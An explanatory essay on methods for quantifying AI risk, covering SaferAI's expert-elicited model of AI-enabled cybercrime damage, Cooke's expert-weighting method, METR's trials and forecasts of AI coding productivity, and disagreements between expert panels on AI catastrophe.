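In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, estimated the risk of AI-enabled cybercrime by settling the structure of the model first and then asking experts to estimate the same numbers. Fouchier and his critics, by contrast, disagreed about the risk of a laboratory accident mainly because each side had built its own model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) reports the cybercrime results, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the method.

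AI companies' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do, such as which hacking tests it can pass. The SaferAI team wanted to estimate the harm in dollars per year, and to publish enough detail for experts to see which number they disagree about.

### Splitting the damage into factors

The team modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. For each one,

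expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the total becomes 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07 times as high, or about $104 million, so changes too small to notice separately can double the damage.

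An attack has several steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is itself a product. Fouchier multiplied the figures for his safeguards as if each would work equally well after the others had failed. The SaferAI team instead asked for the chance that each step would succeed given that the previous one had. Suppose each of three steps succeeds half the time on average. Multiplying those averages gives 12.5%. But if getting through the first step usually means that the victim is poorly defended, the other two might each succeed 90% of the time, which makes the chance of success 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 41%.

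The team first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. These baseline figures come from crime statistics and case studies, which are patchy because attackers rarely report their failures and victims often keep quiet. An outside expert reviewed each model. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the team gave one reviewer a model with twelve probabilities, falsified three of them and warned him that some might be false. He objected to all three, although mildly in places. The team had raised one figure from 50% to 85%, which he called "probably a little high", suggesting 60%. Murray and colleagues print his comments on only these three, so readers can't tell whether he also objected to unaltered figures.

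The team used two sets of test tasks to link the factors to AI's abilities. Cybench has 40 tasks from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they imagined an AI system that reliably solves that task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones, and they estimated each factor for attackers with full access to that system. Their estimates therefore also cover systems that did not exist yet.

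### The IDEA protocol

The *Delphi method*, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, is a common way to question a panel of experts. Each expert gives estimates and reasons separately from the others, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Some studies are very large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026), for example, consulted 272 experts.

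The SaferAI team used a variant called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the model and the background data alone, and gives an estimate with written reasons. The experts then discuss the results as a group, concentrating on the largest disagreements. They estimate again in private and may keep their original answers, since the protocol does not require consensus. Finally, the organisers aggregate the second estimates and let the experts comment.

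For every quantity, the protocol asks four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

People asked for a 90% interval often make it too narrow. In the IDEA protocol, experts choose a range and then state how confident they are that it contains the true value, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. If an expert answers 10% to 50% with 80% confidence, an analyst can treat the ends as the 10th and 90th percentiles and calculate a wider 90% interval from them.

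Murray's team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The model had ten factors at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Each estimate involved four questions, for a total of 200 numbers per round. Between the rounds, superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) led an online discussion. The process can take up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, and people willing to do that may have more faith in such numbers than the 34 who did not take part.

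Some of the answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people who take their colleagues' disagreement seriously might. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This shows that the width of a range meant different things to different experts, but it is little evidence of their accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

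### From nine experts to one estimate

The team turned each expert's answers into probability distributions and combined them by *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws random values many times to see how the result varies. In each run, the computer picked one expert at random, with equal chances, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and calculated the annual damage.

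Using one expert per run keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert thinks AI multiplies each of the four factors by 1.2 and another thinks it doubles each one. Their totals are 2.07 and 16, which average 9.0. Averaging their estimates for each factor first would give 1.6⁴ ≈ 6.6, which is neither expert's total.

The method also makes the mean very sensitive to one high estimate. If eight experts say 1.2 for each factor and the ninth says 3, the first eight each have a total of 2.07 and the ninth has 81. The mean is then 10.8, while the median is still 2.07. In the real study, the human panel's mean for total risk was also above the middle half of the simulated results. Quoting only the mean therefore gives a figure that most of the simulations did not reach.

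The model treats the main factors as independent within a single expert's answers, although more criminals would presumably attack if attacks worked more often. If the number of attackers and the chance of success are each equally likely to stay the same or triple, the average total is four times the baseline when they vary independently and five times when they rise together. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the team replies that modelling such links would require experts to estimate still more numbers, and that experts already interpret even narrow questions differently.

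### What the models found

With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. Expected damage was much higher still for a hypothetical system that solves every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

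Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The count of seven out of nine should also be interpreted cautiously, because the team left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected damage fell. One reason was that the estimates assumed AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. The other was a side effect of the ranges. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the team used a distribution with the mean

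(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the smallest possible value, m the most likely and b the largest. If the baseline values are 100, 200 and 1,500, the mean is 400. Suppose the estimate with AI is 150, 220 and 290. The most likely value has risen by 10%, but the mean has dropped to 220 because the new range has lost its long upper tail. A reader could take this for evidence that AI reduces crime when it reflects only a more confident estimator.

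Other simplifications could make the totals too high or too low. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve in response. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, and the experts may have given too little weight to rare but enormous losses.

These estimates compare a scenario in which criminals use AI with one in which it doesn't help them. They don't measure how much harm any one lab causes, because criminals could use a rival's model instead. To use the results to estimate a lab's net impact, an analyst would have to ask experts about a third scenario, in which only that lab's models are unavailable.

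### Language models as substitute experts

Nine people estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The finding that AI raises the damage in most scenarios therefore rests mainly on Claude's answers.

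A human panel and Claude both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success were all 70% below the panel's, the total would be 0.3³ ≈ 2.7% of the panel's figure. The panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. The panel also became less certain as it considered more capable AI systems, whereas Claude's uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

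In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether a panel of only language models can do this work. Fritz also co-wrote the cyber-risk report. For their main accuracy test, they took published success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one result at a time and had a panel of five simulated experts estimate it from the others. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was 0.91 to 0.98. The first version, from February 2026, reported 0.87 to 0.95.

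The average error was about 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other results. The panels predicted well, though the correlations slightly overstate how well. BountyBench's three types of task differ greatly in difficulty, so predicting the average for each type already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlations averaged 0.71.

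The simulated experts' plausible ranges were much less reliable than their central estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals. This is a serious weakness for estimating a lab's net impact, where the range may matter more than the best guess.

They also compared the panels with human experts. In an earlier study by Murray's team, two groups of people had estimated how often criminals would succeed at one task with AI help. GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by an average of 5 percentage points. But the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points away from the second group. Nobody knows which group was right, so GPT-5.1's agreement with the first doesn't show that its estimates were accurate.

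Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than accuracy, because language models learn from much of the same literature that experts read and could repeat their mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat accuracy on questions with known answers as a necessary test and agreement with experts only as supporting evidence. Disagreement with experts is not necessarily evidence against the models. In a repeat of a study of melting ice sheets, the models' central estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human panel's, but the correct values are still unknown.

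Passing the accuracy test does not show that the models can estimate the harm from AI, because estimating one agent's score from a table of similar agents' scores is much easier than estimating how many people will take up crime. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on two of the three benchmarks became negative. The models had relied heavily on knowing which agents were good, and no comparable table exists for a question about a world without Anthropic.

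A simulated panel of five personas on one language model is also closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. In the ransomware study, the personas' estimates initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after the personas read a summary of one another's answers. Estimates from the same persona on two different language models still differed by 4.4 points after that step.

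The main advantage of simulated experts is that an analyst can question them again at almost no cost. According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After reading their reasoning, the researchers reworded the question and asked it again, which would have been far harder with a human panel. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median.

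### Cooke's classical model

Murray's team gave all nine experts equal weight, even the one who overlooked the baseline. The *classical model*, devised by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the study's analyst knows the answers. For each question, experts state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the answer.

These three numbers create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for measuring how far an expert is from that pattern:

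T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where N is the number of questions, sₖ the share of true answers in bin k and pₖ the share that should be there. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this high by chance, according to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

With ten questions and counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1,

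T = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89,

which gives a score of about 0.83. Counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 give a T of about 15.0 and a score of about 0.002.

| True answers in each bin | What this means | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | The closest match possible with ten questions | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Every 90% interval contained the truth | 0.55 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | Nine intervals contained the truth, but every median was too low | 0.003 |
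| 3, 2, 2, 3 | Only four intervals contained the truth | 0.002 |

The third row shows that the score measures more than how often the intervals contain the true value. This expert's 90% intervals contained the true value nine times out of ten, but the expert's best guesses were always too low.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an *information score*, which rewards narrow ranges. The analyst sets an overall range for each question that covers all the experts' answers and the truth, with a 10% margin at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of that range that a bin occupies, the information score for one question is

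Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ).

If a question's answers can range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 as the values of the percentiles scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The analyst averages each expert's score over all the questions.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If the expert with the wider ranges has a calibration score of 0.83 and the one with the narrower ranges has 0.002, the first gets about 99.5% of the weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the highest score on the same test questions.

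### Whether weighting beats equal weights

The strongest-looking evidence for Cooke's method comes from a test that favoured it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts that Cooke and a colleague compared the method with equal weighting in 45 of its own applications and found that it did better in 44. But they measured success with the same formula that had set the weights, and on the same questions. It would be fairer to calculate the weights from some of the questions and judge the result on the rest.

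Other comparisons favour the method less. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), researchers weighted pandemic forecasts by past performance, though not with Cooke's formula. For human forecasts of deaths, weighting made the combined forecast worse or better depending on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts.

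Weighting should help most when some panel members are poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that simple averages were competitive when all the models were good. The weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable models.

Ten questions are also too few to identify the good experts. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time will still get eight or more out of ten right in 38% of tests. Bolger and Rowe, cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

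Adding questions helps less when their answers depend on the same thing. Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how often they scored below 0.05, which should happen 5% of the time. When the questions were strongly related, the rate was 14% with ten questions, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them provides more information than about 15 independent questions.

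### Test questions for a lab's impact

This would be a particular problem for a panel on AI labs. Suppose an analyst asks experts to forecast next year's revenue, benchmark scores and spending on chips at several companies. If AI advances faster than everyone expects, nearly all the outcomes will be above the experts' median forecasts, and careful experts will get scores like the one in the third row of the table. The analyst would have made one observation about the speed of AI progress and counted it many times.

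Better test questions would cover several assumptions that determine a lab's net impact. An analyst could ask what share of customers switched to a rival during a service failure, to learn how easily they could replace the lab. Company records might also show how many departing safety researchers went to universities, governments or other labs, which would be some evidence of what the staff would do if the lab closed. Other questions could ask for short-term forecasts, such as how many months a rival will take to match a new model or how many companies will adopt a new safety practice within a year.

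Employees would answer questions about company records best, so Cooke's weights would give the most influence to people who own shares in the lab or depend on it for their jobs. An analyst could reduce this problem by using records from companies where none of the experts has worked.

None of these questions directly tests the ability to judge a counterfactual. Predicting the results of randomised trials of AI tools comes closest, because experts can estimate a tool's average effect before anyone has measured it. Murray and colleagues hope to register such predictions for trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Inaccurate predictions would count against their model even if all nine experts had agreed with it.

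## Forecasts recorded before a trial of AI coding tools

In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools and asked economists, machine-learning researchers and the programmers taking part to predict the result. All three groups expected the tools to save a lot of time, but on average the tools slowed the programmers down.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. METR paid them $150 an hour.

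For each task, the developer wrote down what needed doing and estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. After each task, developers reported how long it had taken. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip.

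The researchers estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The raw averages gave +34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for difficulty, S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The table applies each group's average forecast to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

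| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

Even after the trial, the developers thought AI had made them faster. They were reasonably good at forecasting how long tasks would take with AI, as their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, but they misjudged how much difference AI made.

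Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers relied too much on AI because they expected it to help, they knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The trial was too small to show how much each factor mattered, and several would not apply to a beginner or someone starting a new project.

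### What recording a forecast adds

The economists predicted a time saving of 39%, even though they had received a detailed description of the projects and developers. If they had heard the result first, many might have said that people who know a project thoroughly have little to gain from AI.

Recording a forecast also sets the question before the results are known. Someone who had predicted only that AI would make developers "more productive" could have claimed success, because developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. METR asked forecasters to predict the change in time, so they could not switch to another measure afterward. If the forecast is also pre-registered, readers can check when it was collected without relying on the researchers' word.

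Forecasters also need to know how they will be scored. METR offered most of the experts

$50 × (1 − (true ratio − guessed ratio)²),

where the ratio compares the average times in the two conditions, and paid nothing if the result was negative. An expert whose guess was off by 0.5 would get $37.50.

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. METR's rule is not quite proper, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody could lose money. Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance that the ratio is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 3. Reporting the mean, 1.8, would earn $10.80 on average, while reporting 1 would earn $30. Few experts can have been that unsure, so the flaw probably made little difference.

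For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an analyst averages them over many questions. A critic who gives a 70% chance that rivals will copy a lab's safety policy scores 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they don't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is proper. If the critic believes 70% and says so, the expected score is

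0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21,

but claiming 90% to sound more convincing would raise it to 0.25.

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) argue in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers should collect forecasts of results much more systematically. Scientists judge a new finding partly by how surprising it is, but they rarely have a record of what their field believed beforehand. *Predict science to improve science* also proposes comparing results with the average expert forecast instead of only with zero. METR's result is barely distinguishable from no effect, because its interval starts at +2%, but even that end is 40 percentage points from the machine-learning experts' forecast. Since the experts expected a large effect, a trial that found none would also have been informative. Recorded forecasts might therefore make journals more willing to publish such results.

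Other forecasters make similar mistakes. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found in *Forecasting Social Science* that people overestimate the effects of experimental treatments on average, although the average forecast still predicts the actual effect fairly well. Their data cover 53,298 forecasts across 100 projects, with results for 66 of the projects. Shrinking the forecasts, as Karnofsky proposed for charities, could correct a consistent overestimate, but it could not have turned the time saving that experts predicted for METR's trial into a slowdown.

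Credentials are also a poor guide to choosing forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found that neither citations nor academic rank was associated with better forecasts. In the later study, people who were more confident were less accurate. Expertise may help more with forecasting social trends. In the tournaments described in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, social scientists did no better on average than simple statistical models or 802 members of the public, but those working in their own specialism were more accurate. An analyst who assembles a panel on AI labs could include a few non-experts and a simple extrapolation, to check whether the experts forecast any better.

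### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with the trial. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

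Both intervals include zero, and both estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks that were assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

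Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer submits only those six, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment can't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit.

It was also hard to measure how many hours a task took, because developers increasingly did other work while an AI agent handled it. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

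Surveys don't require participants to work without AI, but they depend on the kind of self-assessment that proved unreliable in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller increases in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. For example, someone might use AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a week, but they would never have built it without AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Partly because of that trial, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

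Work can also be delayed after the code is written. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software. When firms used agents, code review took longer and more of the code needed revision.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task and comparing two AI models. In the pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 8/4.4 ≈ 1.8. Participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and none of them had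 to work without AI. But the design measures only the improvement from one model to another on one task, not how much faster people are with AI than without it.

METR's largest recent study looked at a whole company, Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted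 most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help competitors move faster.

This time the forecasts seem to have been too low. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The two results are compatible, because the first trial measured individual tasks and this assessment measured a company's overall progress. But a forecaster who responded to the first result by halving every claimed benefit of AI could have done badly on the second.

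### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and that August he joined an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He judged that superforecasters and the general public did worst, that AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

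| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
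| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently 2026 |

The final outcome is provisional because formal validation could take years. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. If the proof holds, his Brier score on that question is (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. A few months before the announcement, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving such a problem during 2026, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. One miss at 5% is weak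 evidence of poor forecasting, since events with that probability should happen one time in twenty.

The misses in the table are not independent either. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would continue. His early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. One mistake about the pace of AI could therefore explain several of his errors, just as one surprise could ruin an expert's score on Cooke's test questions. Todd also realised that he had misread low scores. With steady progress, a score can take as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

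His praise for company leaders is harder to assess. He suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well, but he chose that correction after seeing the results. A fair test would apply it to the leaders' next predictions. Their predictions also help them raise money, so even an accurate one may not reflect what they believe.

Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Forecasters underestimated the top score on the hacking benchmark Cybench by 20 percentage points. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters for 2025 underestimated revenue growth but overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Most forecasters also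 correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, as Todd acknowledges.

Even short-range forecasts can be wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the survey of 47 specialists and now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, with ten months of the year still left. Readers could see the mistake because she had dated and published her forecasts.

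All these questions had answers that someone could look up, unlike the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People who underestimated test scores did not necessarily underestimate the danger, because the danger also depends on how well safeguards work.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A *conditional forecast* is a prediction of what will follow if some event happens, while a *causal forecast* is a prediction of what difference the event will make. In Alexander's example, forecasters in 2025 expect a weaker economy in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 American election. They may think that Democratic policies would harm the economy, or that a weak economy would help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027. If the Democrats win, forecasters can check the conditional forecast against the 2027 economy, but they won't be able to observe how the economy would have done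 had the Democrats lost.

The same mistake could make a lab's caution look dangerous. In this invented example, a lab usually pauses training if its tests reveal something alarming.

| Test results | How likely they are | Chance that the lab pauses | Chance of an accident if it pauses | Chance of an accident if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Reassuring | 80% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

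A pause makes an accident less likely whatever the tests show. But four out of five pauses follow alarming results, so the chance of an accident given a pause is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 4% ≈ 25%.

Only one in twenty of the cases without a pause follow alarming results, and the chance of an accident in those cases is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 7%.

Both conditional forecasts are correct, but someone who reads them as causal will wrongly conclude that pausing more than triples the risk. To find the effect of pausing, the analyst has to compare always pausing with never pausing across the same mix of test results. The risk is 9.2% with always pausing (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4%) and 12% with never pausing, so pausing lowers the risk by 2.8 percentage points.

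Causal forecasts could be scored against METR's trial because METR randomly assigned the tasks for which developers could use AI. Easy and hard tasks were therefore equally likely to end up in either group. Forecasts of Anthropic's net impact can't be scored this way, because nobody can randomly assign the AI industry to have Anthropic or not.

Even conditional forecasts about AI can be hard to score. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated, among other things, how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. If AI doesn't reach that level by 2027, nobody can score the answers. If it does and progress speeds up that much, a high estimate can score well even if a surge in spending on chips caused the acceleration.

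Alexander describes a possible way to turn conditional forecasts into causal ones. A forecaster can add conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. This works only if the list includes whatever affects both the event and the outcome. An analyst who left the test results out of the example above would still get the wrong sign, however many other conditions the forecast included. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but knows of no study of how well it works.

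AI systems may not be ready for conditional forecasting. They do well on ordinary forecasting questions, although people dispute how well. Alexander writes that they now equal or beat the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claims only rough equality. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that superforecasters still lead the benchmark overall, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved since then but still trailed the best superforecasters.

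The institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, then play on from that point many times with and without a change to one decision. The difference in average outcomes is the true causal effect, so they can score forecasts against it. They can also ask ordinary and conditional questions about the same game and measure how much accuracy falls from one type of question to the next.

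The games are much simpler than the real world, but Alexander hopes the drop in accuracy between types of question will be similar in both, even if every real forecast is harder. If so, an analyst could use an AI system's record on ordinary questions about the AI industry to estimate how far to trust its causal forecasts. The analyst could check a forecast about a lab's existence only indirectly, through proxies such as how quickly rivals copy its safety policies. In *Freeciv*, though, researchers could remove one civilisation from a saved game and see how the others fare without it.

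## Panels that disagree about AI catastrophe

Two panels of AI experts, whose results came out in 2026, gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that differed by a factor of about 70. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The experts gave an average of 21.5% to a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities, and at least 10% to 18 of the 24 risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on the institute's panel gave 0.3% to an AI catastrophe of any kind. The table compares the two surveys, and its details of that panel's questions come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

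| | Delphi study | Institute's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September to November 2025 | May to June 2026 |
| People | Specialists in AI risk | AI experts from industry, academia and policy |
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | Over 10% of the people alive die within five years |
| Format | Divide 100 points among five levels of harm | Give a probability |
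| Published figure | Mean | Median |

### Two definitions of catastrophe

Much of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The Delphi study's definition includes financial losses and harms such as "global democratic collapse", which could happen without any deaths. The institute's 0.3% figure covers only catastrophes in which AI kills about 800 million people or more.

The institute's panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives

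0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 15%.

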